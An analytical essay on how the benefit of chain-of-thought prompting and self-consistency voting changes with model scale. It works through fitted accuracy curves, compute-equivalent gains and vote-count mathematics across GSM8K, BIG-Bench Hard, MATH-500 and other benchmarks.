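Llama-2 70B took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is 840 units, so *x* is 2.924. With direct answering, its log-odds are 1.09 × 2.924 − 4.77 = −1.58, an accuracy of 17%. With CoT, they are 2.04 × 2.924 − 5.53 = 0.44, an accuracy of 61%.

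The paper gives only the formulas. The scores in the next table come from the same calculation at four levels of compute, each ten times the previous one.

| Llama-2-equivalent compute | *x* | Direct answering | CoT | CoT with SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10²² FLOP (Llama-2 7B) | 1.92 | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP (Llama-2 70B) | 2.92 | 17% | 61% | 66% |
| 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (ten times 70B) | 3.92 | 38% | 92% | 95% |
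| 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a hundred times 70B) | 4.92 | 65% | 99% | 99% |

Meta never trained Llama-2 models as large as those in the last two rows, so the values there are extrapolations that assume the fitted curves still hold at those sizes.

Subtracting the direct-answering column from the CoT column gives gains of 10, 44, 54 and 34 points. The largest gain on the curves is 56 points, at about five times the compute of Llama-2 70B, where direct answering would score 31% and CoT 87%. In log-odds, the gain is

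$$(2.04x - 5.53) - (1.09x - 4.77) = 0.95x - 0.76,$$

which comes to 1.1, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 in the four rows and has no upper limit.

As compute decreases, the log-odds gain reaches zero at *x* = 0.8, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and below that CoT lowers accuracy, according to the fit. But both curves are at 2% accuracy at the crossing, or about 20 right answers on a test of 1,000 problems, and the predicted loss at 10²¹ FLOP is less than half a percentage point. The crossing is also far below the smallest Llama-2 model, so its position depends on how well small models from other families represent Llama-2 models of that size, which don't exist.

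Wei and colleagues' survey of emergent abilities put the start of CoT's benefit on word problems at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The fitted curves cross at a twentieth of that compute, and they imply that a Llama-2 model at the survey's threshold would already gain 15 points from CoT.

### Why the gain in points has to fall again

Accuracy with CoT can't exceed 100%, so the gain can't exceed whatever direct answering leaves unsolved. Nor can it exceed the CoT score itself, since the direct-answering score can't be negative. With *p*₀ for direct answering and *p*₁ for CoT, as before,

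$$G \le \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0).$$

The gain from a technique, *p*₁ − *p*₀, can't exceed *p*₁ or 1 − *p*₀. The first limit is close to zero for a very weak model and the second is close to zero for a very strong one, so if the technique helps at all in between, its gain must rise and then fall as models get stronger. On the fitted curves, at a hundred times the compute of Llama-2 70B, direct answering is 35 points short of perfect accuracy, and CoT gains 34 of those points.

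The gain in percentage points can rise and then fall as models get stronger, even when the technique works equally well at every scale. Suppose a technique always adds 2 to the log-odds. It would raise a model's score from 5% to 28%, a gain of 23 points, from 27% to 73%, a gain of 46, or from 90% to 98.5%, a gain of only 8.5. Judging by points alone could lead a reader to conclude that the technique suits middling models and stops working on strong ones. Measured by the share of errors removed, CoT becomes more effective throughout the fitted GSM8K curves, even where its gain in points is shrinking. It removes 11% of the errors of Llama-2 7B, 53% of those of Llama-2 70B, and 88% and 97% of those of the two hypothetical models.

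The exact position of the peak follows from the slopes. A logistic curve with slope *b* rises by *bp*(1 − *p*) per unit of *x*, so the gain stops growing when

$$2.04\,p_1(1-p_1) = 1.09\,p_0(1-p_0).$$

The CoT curve is nearly twice as steep in log-odds as the direct-answering curve. But when the CoT curve reaches 87%, it is flattening, while the direct-answering curve is approaching 50%, where it rises fastest.

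Accuracy on GSM8K has a ceiling even though log-odds do not. At the top of the table, the fit gives 98.9% for CoT and 99.4% for SC, a difference of 0.5 in log-odds and about five problems in a thousand. If as many as 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, which is Cobbe and colleagues' upper estimate, a model that solved every sound problem and missed every faulty one would score 98%. GSM8K couldn't measure growth in the log-odds gain beyond that point, so it can't be used to check the formula's implication that the gain grows "without limit".

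### The gain as a multiple of training compute

Points on one benchmark are hard to compare with points on another, so Davidson and colleagues proposed converting every improvement into training compute. They measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, with and without the technique, then estimate the training compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without it. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is *C*′/*C*. A CEG of 5 means that the technique helps as much on that benchmark as training with five times the compute.

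They suggested that future work could fit scaling curves with and without a technique and compute the CEG from those, which is possible with the GSM8K formulas. If *k* is the CEG, direct answering with *k* times the compute must have the same log-odds as CoT:

$$1.09\,(x + \log_{10} k) - 4.77 = 2.04x - 5.53.$$

Solving for *k* gives

$$\log_{10} k = \frac{0.95x - 0.76}{1.09}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k \approx \left(\frac{\bar C}{6.3\times 10^{21}}\right)^{0.87},$$

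where *C̄* is Llama-2-equivalent compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the CEG by about 7.4.

Davidson and colleagues also mention the equally valid alternative of asking how much *less* training compute a model with the technique would need to match one without it. Setting the CoT formula at *x* − log₁₀ *k* equal to the direct-answering formula at *x* gives the same expression with 2.04 instead of 1.09 in the denominator, so the two definitions lead to quite different numbers.

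| Llama-2-equivalent compute | Gain in log-odds | CEG (extra compute that direct answering needs) | Factor by which CoT cuts compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.1 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.0 | 71 | 9.8 |
| Ten times 70B | 3.0 | 530 | 29 |
| A hundred times 70B | 3.9 | 3,900 | 83 |

Llama-2 7B with CoT and Llama-2 70B without it both score about 17% on the fitted curves. CoT therefore raises the 7B model's score as much as a nearly tenfold increase in compute would, and it would allow the 70B model's score to be matched with about a tenth of the compute. The CEG assigns this factor of about 10 to the 7B model, while the saving assigns it to the 70B model, so Llama-2 70B has a CEG of 71 but a saving of 9.8. The two definitions would agree at every scale only if the curves with and without CoT were parallel.

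All these factors refer to training compute and leave out the compute used to write the steps. Davidson and colleagues estimate that CoT increases the compute needed to generate each answer by up to ten times. This is far less than the compute needed to retrain a model at 71 times the scale, but it is needed for every question.

### How much of the CEG is extrapolation

The CEG of 9.5 for Llama-2 7B is well supported because it depends on the direct-answering curve only up to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the training compute of Llama-2 70B. The other CEGs depend on the curve at far higher compute. A model answering directly would need 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match Llama-2 70B with CoT, which is about ten times the largest training run in the paper's main table, that of Llama-3 70B. It would need more than 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match a model ten times larger than Llama-2 70B, and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the last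 row.

The best models in the original test scored only around 40% with direct answering. The direct-answering curve reaches 40% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and the CoT curve at about 3 × 10²³, so the largest CEG supported by an observed direct-answering score is about 30. Any larger estimate assumes that the logistic curve continues as fitted.

Small errors in the fit also change the CEG much more than they change the gain in points. Suppose the direct-answering curve passed through the same point for Llama-2 7B but had a slope of 1.3 instead of 1.09. Llama-2 70B would then score 20% with direct answering instead of 17%, a difference about the size of the forecast's typical error. Its gain would drop only from 44 points to 41, but its CEG would drop from 71 to 25. For the model ten times larger, the CEG would drop from 530 to 91. The saving for Llama-2 70B would drop only from 9.8 to 7.7.

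This happens because direct answering improves so slowly on GSM8K that matching any sizeable gain takes an enormous amount of compute, and how much depends mainly on the slope of the direct-answering line. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may mean that extra compute barely helps without the technique. Accuracy points are a safer unit for predicting how well a model will do with CoT. If the gain is measured in compute, the saving is the better measure, because it compares the stronger model's direct-answering score with the CoT scores of weaker models, which already exist.

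### The estimate of more than 9

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with a technique beat a larger model of the same family without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the CEG. For CoT, they used Wei and colleagues' results for PaLM. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% with CoT, and the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without it. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the compute ratio equals the parameter ratio, about 9. The smaller model with CoT also beat the larger one without it on MAWPS, another collection of word problems.

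This method therefore could not give the 62-billion model a CEG above nine, because there was no PaLM larger than the 540-billion model to compare it with. Extending the nearly straight line through the log-odds of PaLM's three direct-answering scores gives a rough estimate of the actual CEG. The line would reach 29.9% at about 60 times the 62-billion model's compute, and 56.9%, the 540-billion model's score with CoT, at about 190 times the 540-billion model's compute.

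The Llama-2 curves, evaluated at the two PaLM models' training compute, give CEGs of 28 and 190. The near-perfect agreement for the larger model must be partly luck, since ability increases with compute at different rates in the two families and three PaLM models are too few for a precise line. But both families suggest a CEG in the tens at around 3 × 10²³ FLOP and in the hundreds at around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if their direct-answering lines remain accurate when extended that far.

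The PaLM figures may be too high because Google trained the 540-billion-parameter model on too little text for its size. Better use of the same compute would have produced a higher direct-answering score. Davidson and colleagues say this undertraining makes them overestimate the CEG. It would also make PaLM's direct-answering line too shallow, which raises the figures of 60 and 190.

They measured each technique at only one scale, avoided extrapolating to larger models, and left open how the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) changes with compute. For CoT on GSM8K, the fitted curves suggest that the CEG grows almost in proportion to compute. This result depends on one benchmark and on the relation between compute and ability in one model family, but it is enough to show that quoting a CEG without a scale can mislead by a factor of ten or more.

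### Techniques that shift a line and techniques that tilt it

Much work on AI progress assumes that an improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, describes capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute, with slope *k* and intercept *b*. Its main estimate assumes that better algorithms raise only *b*, so all models gain the same amount regardless of their compute. If algorithms also raise *k*, the gain can be much larger for big training runs than for small ones. The paper leaves measuring this effect to future work because it would require evidence from training runs of very different sizes.

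On GSM8K, CoT lowers the intercept from −4.77 to −5.53, which is why the curves cross, and raises the slope from 1.09 to 2.04. If CoT had only raised the intercept, its CEG would have been the same for every model, and results from small models would have been enough to measure it.

Something similar has happened in model design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extended the CEG from a single number to a function of compute and trained small models to measure it, using the saving definition. Most of the changes tested, such as different activation functions and ways of encoding word positions, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the factor hardly varied with scale. But the saving from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, the type behind today's language models, grew with scale. An LSTM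 needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly weak level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels, which the paper takes from the trend among notable models, gives a factor of about 77.

These experiments tested training methods and measured errors in predicting text, so they provide no direct evidence about prompting. But they make it less surprising that one technique's CEG could grow steadily while another's stays constant. The largest transformers in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2017 is a long extrapolation, as are the higher CEGs for CoT.

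Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that when a gain grows with scale, measured progress depends on the baseline, which applies to CoT too. If a developer always uses the same CoT prompt and trains each new model with ten times the compute of the last, the prompt's CEG over direct answering grows by a factor of 7.4 each time, though nobody has improved the prompt. Measured against last year's CoT, the technique hasn't progressed, and the whole improvement comes from compute. A forecaster who counts the extra compute and the growing CEG as separate sources of progress may count the same improvement twice unless they fix one baseline.

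### Reading the gain for a model outside the Llama-2 family

The table of four points applies only to Llama-2 models. Any other model can have a different equivalent compute on each curve, so its gain has to be estimated from its own benchmark scores. Phi-2 and BLOOM show how much this matters.

Putting Phi-2's seven benchmark scores into the two formulas gives log-odds of −1.74 for direct answering and 0.81 for CoT, or 15% and 69%. For BLOOM, the same steps give 5% and 9%. The table compares these gains with the vertical gap between the Llama-2 curves at a single point.

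| How the gain is read | Phi-2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's own benchmark scores (correct) | 54 points | 4 points |
| Gap at its actual training compute | 2 points | 31 points |
| Gap at its equivalent compute for direct answering | 39 points | 5 points |
| Gap at its equivalent compute for CoT | 49 points | 4 points |

Actual training compute is the worst choice. Phi-2 took less than a tenth as much compute to train as BLOOM, so the chart would show CoT hardly helping Phi-2 and helping BLOOM a lot, the reverse of what the formulas predict. Equivalent compute gives much better predictions, but they are still off by up to 15 points for Phi-2, whose two equivalents differ by a factor of two. BLOOM's two equivalents are almost the same, so the choice between them hardly matters.

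Phi-2 also shows that the direct-answering score isn't enough to determine the gain. The formulas put it 2 points below Llama-2 70B with direct answering and 8 points above it with CoT.

The CEG also depends on which model family's compute one counts, as Davidson and colleagues note. CoT improves Phi-2 as much as an increase of about 220 times in Llama-2-equivalent compute would. But a line through the two Phi models shows direct answering improving more slowly in that family, by only 0.59 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. In Phi compute, the same gain from 15% to 69% would therefore take a roughly 19,000-fold increase. That figure is too unreliable to take seriously, since it comes from two models and a very long extrapolation, but it shows how one forecast gain can produce two CEGs nearly a hundredfold apart.

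### BIG-Bench Hard and tasks where CoT does little

On BIG-Bench Hard, the slope is 1.26 for direct answering and 1.62 for CoT. CoT therefore increases the slope by less than a third, whereas it almost doubles it on GSM8K. The intercepts are −4.87 and −5.03, so the gain in log-odds is 0.36*x* − 0.16. The next table applies the same arithmetic to both benchmarks.

| Llama-2-equivalent compute | GSM8K gain (points) | BIG-Bench Hard gain (points) | GSM8K CEG | BIG-Bench Hard CEG |
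|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 44 | 19 | 71 | 5.1 |
| Ten times 70B | 54 | 27 | 530 | 9.9 |
| A hundred times 70B | 34 | 16 | 3,900 | 19 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain in points also rises and then falls as compute increases. It peaks at 28 points, at between six and seven times the compute of Llama-2 70B. This is close to where the gain peaks on GSM8K, but the peak is about half as high. A tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the CEG, compared with multiplying it by 7.4 on GSM8K. The BIG-Bench Hard estimates are also less certain relative to their size, since the typical error in the gain could be up to 15 points, based on the reported errors.

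A likely reason for the smaller gain is that BIG-Bench Hard averages 23 tasks, and CoT helps much more with some kinds of task than others. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct answering from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories together, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. BIG-Bench Hard had the largest gain of any benchmark in these other categories, but much of it consists of counting, sorting or deduction.

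They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. CoT raised GSM8K scores by as much as 66.9 points, 11 more than the peak of the Llama-2 curves, so that peak isn't a maximum for models in general. On MMLU, CoT and direct answering scored almost the same, except when the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. These questions accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain.

Davidson and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their estimate with data from Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). For a 52-billion-parameter model, the CEG of CoT was 1.2 on MMLU, 1.3 on a logic test, 1.4 on TruthfulQA, between 1.4 and 1.7 on three sets of science questions, and 2 on HellaSwag. The gain on these benchmarks didn't noticeably increase between 52 and 175 billion parameters. The models were probably better trained for their size than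 PaLM, which may explain part of the difference, but the choice of tasks probably explains more. If the gain is small at both sizes, the two curves are close to parallel, and the steep growth on GSM8K is little help in predicting the gain on these benchmarks.

On AQuA, the one maths benchmark in that set, CoT raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points. Yet the fitted CEG was 0.05, which would mean that CoT was as harmful as cutting training compute by 95%. With direct answering, the larger model had happened to score worse than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the fitted baseline sloped downwards and the conversion to compute made no sense.

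## Why the gain from voting rises and then shrinks

SC takes a separate vote on each question, so its effect depends on which answers the model gives to that question and how often it gives each one. A benchmark score gives little information about either.

Let *p_q* be the probability that a single sampled chain of thought reaches the right answer to question *q*, and *V_m(q)* the probability that the right answer wins a vote among *m* samples. On a benchmark with *Q* questions, the gain from SC over a single sampled chain is

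$$G_m = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q \left[V_m(q) - p_q\right].$$

If the samples are independent, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability as *m* grows. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the winner therefore converges to the model's most frequent answer, as long as there is only one. Voting helps on questions where the right answer leads, hurts where a wrong answer leads, and changes nothing where the model always gives the same answer. With unlimited samples, *V* is 1 or 0, so the gain becomes

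$$G_\infty = \frac{1}{Q}\left[\sum_{\text{right answer leads}} (1-p_q) \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong answer leads}} p_q\right].$$

Voting helps a weak model little because the right answer is seldom the most common one, so few terms are positive. A very strong model also gains little, because the right answer is nearly always the most common but each positive term, 1 − *p_q*, is close to zero. The gain is largest in between, when the right answer is the most common on many questions without appearing in every sample.

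### Five votes between two answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers. With five votes, the right answer needs at least three, which happens with probability

$$V_5 = 10p^3 - 15p^4 + 6p^5 .$$

Five votes raise a 60% chance of being right to 68% and lower a 40% chance to 32%. A benchmark split evenly between these two kinds of question scores 50% with or without voting, because the gains and losses cancel. The largest gain from five votes is 15 points, when *p* is about 76%, and the largest loss is also 15 points, when *p* is about 24%.

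More votes can also turn a gain into a loss. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. It scores 67.5% with one sample and 70% with five, because accuracy rises to nearly 100% on the easy questions and drops only to 41% on the hard ones. With 41 samples the score is about 63%, and it keeps falling towards 50% as more are added. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports this rise and fall in real voting systems and also attributes it to a mix of easy and hard questions.

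### How 40% can win

A right answer with 40% of the probability loses to a single wrong answer with 60%. But if the other 60% is split evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer is four times as likely as any of them. Five votes, with ties broken at random, then raise its chance of winning from 40% to 60%, and unlimited votes would raise it to 100%.

Single-sample accuracy therefore doesn't determine the gain from SC, even with the number of samples fixed. Two models could both score 40% on a benchmark, and voting with five samples could lower one score by 8 points and raise the other by 20. A third model with the same score might always answer 40% of the questions correctly and always give the same wrong answer to each of the others, in which case voting wouldn't change its score.

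In practice, voting helps much more when a model's errors are scattered across different wrong answers. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 sampled answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. A single sample was right 27% of the time and the vote 45% of the time, but the model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half of its attempts. More than half of the vote's score therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where the right answer was still the most common one.

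On multiple-choice tests, errors have fewer wrong answers to spread across. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) works through three votes on a question with three options. If each vote is right with probability *q* and all the errors fall on one wrong option, the right answer wins with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*). If the errors are split evenly between both wrong options, a three-way tie becomes possible, which adds *q*(1 − *q*)²/2. For *q* = 40%, the right answer wins 35% of the time when errors fall on one option and 42% when they are split.

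*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this concentration as the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. The study used two Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning using the same parameters. Wrong answers matched 61% to 77% of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and 10% to 26% of the time on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers.

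Turning reasoning on made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. On MATH-500, the rate at which the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers coincided rose from 38% to 51%. This should make voting less effective on questions where only a minority of samples are right. Across the study's eight model configurations, voting found the right answer on 9.8% of such questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were few such questions for reasoning models, and the result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

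### How quickly the vote settles

Voting over two samples is exactly as accurate as taking one, because if the two disagree, the vote is a tie and is broken at random. With three or more samples, how quickly the most frequent answer comes to win the vote depends on how much more frequent it is than the next one.

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, derived a limit on the remaining error. If the two most frequent answers have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that *x* samples elect anything other than the most frequent answer is at most

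$$\text{err}(x) \le \exp\!\left(-x\left[(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2 + \varepsilon\right]\right),$$

where ε shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The squared difference is called the margin. It is 0.02 for the question with a 60% right answer and one 40% rival, and 0.1 for the question with a 40% right answer and six rivals at 10%. The error therefore falls five times as fast on the second question, even though the model gets it right less often. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 23 additional samples there and about 114 on the first.

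In tests on MMLU, MATH and GPQA Diamond, the speed at which errors fell correlated strongly with the margin (0.86 to 1.00). Errors fell 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as expected from the margin alone.

A whole benchmark behaves differently from a single question, because it mixes questions with different margins. If *f*(*m*) is the density of questions with margin *m*, the average error is

$$\text{err}(x) = \int_0^1 e^{-mx} f(m)\,dm .$$

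Questions with large margins soon contribute almost nothing to the error, and near-ties make up most of what remains. If the density *f*(*m*) is proportional to *m*^(−1/2) near zero, the average error falls as *x*^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples. We can expect this density if small gaps between √*p*₁ and √*p*₂ are about equally common at every size, because the margin is the square of that gap.

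The derivation assumes independent samples, infinitely many questions, and an error equal to its exponential upper bound. It also assumes that the right answer is the model's most likely answer on every question. On a real benchmark, a wrong answer is the most likely one for some questions, and more samples lower the scores on those. The power law describes how quickly the vote approaches its limiting score, but not what that score is. To forecast the gain, one also needs to know how many questions have the right answer as the most likely one.

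Feng and colleagues tested the law on complete benchmarks. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on GSM8K, error followed a power law at every temperature they tried. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GPQA Diamond, the score often rose and fell as they added samples. Feng and colleagues suggest that multiple choice concentrates errors on a few options, so a wrong answer gets the most votes more often. This fits Althoubi's measurements.

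Giving every question the same number of samples is also wasteful, since some questions settle after a few votes and others need hundreds. Feng and colleagues instead kept sampling the questions whose winner was least certain. At temperature 0.8, this matched the error of 64 samples per question with about a seventh as many on average. They measured this only on questions where the model's most frequent answer was right; on the others, settling the vote sooner means reaching the wrong answer with fewer samples.

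### Forty samples in 2022

The first reported gains from SC were much larger than those in most recent studies. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought per question, compared the vote with greedy CoT, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows their results on GSM8K and on the easier word problems in MultiArith, with log-odds gains calculated from their scores. UL2 is a public Google model with 20 billion parameters, and the two code-davinci models are versions of GPT-3.

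| Model | GSM8K, CoT → SC | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) | MultiArith, CoT → SC | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1% → 7.3% | 3.2 | 0.6 | 10.7% → 15.0% | 4.3 |
| code-davinci-001 | 14.6% → 23.4% | 8.8 | 0.6 | 59.5% → 82.7% | 23.2 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% → 27.7% | 10.6 | 0.6 | 51.8% → 75.7% | 23.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% → 74.4% | 17.9 | 0.8 | 94.7% → 99.3% | 4.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1% → 78.0% | 17.9 | 0.9 | 96.2% → 100% | 3.8 |

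On MultiArith, the gain from voting rises from 4 points to 24 as models get stronger, then falls back to 4 because the strongest models had almost no room to improve. Wang and colleagues concluded that the gain grows with model size, which holds for GSM8K, where even the best model started at only 60%. UL2 scored 0% with CoT when asked to join the last letters of four words, and it still scored 0% with 40 votes.

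Much of the benefit of voting came from varying the reasoning. LaMDA scored 17.1% on GSM8K with one greedy chain and 27.7% with a vote among 40 sampled chains. When Wang and colleagues instead shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and took a vote among the greedy answers, it scored only 19.2%. The greedy chains probably repeated the same mistakes, so the extra votes added little.

### How much of the difference is the number of samples

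Ruan and colleagues used five samples and found that SC improves with model capability much less steeply than CoT does. In log-odds, the trend is very similar to the one in the 2022 results, although the two findings seem to conflict. The gain in the table grows by 0.25 between UL2 and code-davinci-002, and the fitted formulas for greedy CoT and SC imply growth of 0.26 over the same range of CoT scores. Such close agreement is partly luck, since the 2022 comparison has only five models, but both studies suggest a weak trend on GSM8K. For comparison, the log-odds gain from CoT rose by 2.0 between the smallest and largest PaLM models.

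The formulas' predictions differ from the measured results mainly in the size of the gain. At PaLM's chain-of-thought score of 56.5%, the formulas predict that self-consistency with five samples adds about 5 points, while Wang and colleagues measured a gain of 18 points with 40 samples.

The number of samples can explain part of this. If the remaining error falls as *x*^(−1/2) from the first sample on, five samples give about two thirds of the gain from 40, which would reduce 18 points to 12. That share is probably too high, because the formula also predicts a gain from two samples, where there is none. Wang and colleagues reported that UL2 scored 9.5% on MultiArith with one sample, 11.3% with five, 12.3% with ten and 15.0% with 40.

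Those scores also show why the baseline matters. A single sampled chain did worse than UL2's greedy chain, which scored 10.7%. The first few votes therefore mostly made up for what random sampling had lost, and five samples beat greedy CoT by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.3 for 40. On AQuA, a multiple-choice maths test, the advantage over greedy CoT was 1.3 points with five samples and 3.3 with 40. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples to get most of the gain. That is reasonable advice if the alternative is one random sample, but the UL2 scores don't support it if the alternative is greedy CoT. (They are noisy, with a standard deviation of one to three points at the lower counts.)

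The number of samples probably accounts for around half of the difference in size, and differences in models and sampling settings account for the rest. The flat trend also appears with 40 samples, so the number of samples isn't needed to explain it. The trend may be specific to GSM8K, since on MultiArith the log-odds gain rose from 0.4 for UL2 to 2.1 for PaLM.

### Strong models on tests they have nearly solved

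On GSM8K, voting added fewer percentage points as models improved. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect of voting from published logs with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Voting raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 77% to 87% and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 93% to 97%. The larger model gained fewer points, but its errors fell by 57%, compared with 43% for the smaller model.

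Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more extreme case. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that it scored 98% on MATH-500 with one chain of thought, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo concludes that a gain of 1.6 points rarely justifies about 15 times the cost. But voting over 15 chains removed four fifths of the errors, and the gain in log-odds was 1.6, twice what PaLM gained on GSM8K in 2022. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm the errors would do.

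This result rests on very few questions. Loo ran a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 250 questions, and the scores for Pro fit a set of the same size. If Pro was also tested on 250, its errors fell from five to one. Even if the extra samples fixed four answers and spoiled none, a sign test would give *p* = 0.125. Also, a second model read the chains of thought and picked the most consistent answer instead of taking a vote, so it could have chosen a well-argued minority answer over a popular one.

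Flash-Lite's score on MATH-500 rose up to about ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo attributes the decline to extra samples adding occasional mistakes to questions the model already solves. That would be unlikely in a real vote, because if the right answer is already the most common, more samples make it more likely to win. Althoubi found that on questions the model mostly got right, voting produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time. The decline could come from questions where a wrong answer is the most common, from the model that combined the answers, or from chance, since one question in 250 is worth 0.4 points.

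Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested four newer models on 100 GSM8K problems, using an actual vote.

| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |

With 100 problems, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 with one sample runs from 69% to 86%. Of the eight changes from the single-sample score, only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples has a *p*-value below 0.05, at 0.031. Correcting for eight comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.006, so none of the changes is convincing.

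The scores are also suspect. The best models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, so 78% is far too low for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The study limited each response to 1,024 tokens and, when no answer was clearly marked, took the last number in the text. If these rules caused many of the errors, voting was partly correcting for cut-off or misread responses. A score of 74.3% also can't come from 100 graded problems worth one point each, so some results must be missing.

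Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several lines of reasoning. But each sample came from a separate request with the same prompt, so the model had no earlier attempt to reconsider. The drop has a *p*-value of 0.58, so chance is enough to explain it. These results are too weak to show whether voting helps or hurts current frontier models on GSM8K.

### Where voting still has room to help

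Harder benchmarks are more informative. Althoubi compared taking one sample with taking eight, using four reasoning configurations (two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and two Olmo 3 models) and four others (the same Qwen3 models with reasoning off and two Gemma 3 models).

| Benchmark | Gain with reasoning (points) | Gain without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 3.5 |
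| AIME | 9.2 | 4.7 |

The reasoning models gained most from voting on AIME and least on MATH-500, where they already scored about 96% and had little room to improve. With reasoning turned off, the two Qwen3 models answered about 79% of the AIME questions wrong in more than half of their attempts, so the right answer seldom had enough votes to win and voting helped little. With reasoning turned on, they failed that often on only 14% to 17% of the questions.

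On MATH-500, reasoning models and the others both removed about a quarter of their remaining errors on average, so the whole difference in points gained came from how many errors each group started with. But on the other four benchmarks, reasoning models removed 16% of their errors and the others 9%.

A hard benchmark doesn't guarantee a large gain either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model sampled 80 times on each of 120 questions from 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions. A single sample was right 75.6% of the time, and the vote was right 78.3% of the time. All 80 samples were right on 43% of the questions and none were right on 8%, so voting could change the result on only about half the questions. On some of those, the right answer came up but a wrong one was more common.

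Average accuracy can also hide large changes on individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond from two small models without reasoning training. Voting raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

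The limiting formula for the gain shows how the average can improve even when most questions get worse. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, the right answer must have a probability below one half, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. If the right answer is the most likely one, its probability on a four-option test may be only slightly above one quarter, so voting can raise accuracy by nearly 75 points. The largest losses Bahuguna found were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. Large gains on a minority of questions narrowly outweighed smaller losses on the majority. On the 151 questions Bahuguna set aside to test predictions made in advance, voting left Qwen's average unchanged at 31.8%.

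Changing how the votes are drawn or counted has had little success. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes experiments on olympiad-level problems from the AIMO 3 competition, with a model that was right in about 69% of single attempts. Voting helped, but varying the prompts, adjusting the temperature and mixing strategies did no better than plain self-consistency. Small improvements would have been hard to detect, because 21 runs of the same system scored between 34 and 42 out of 50.

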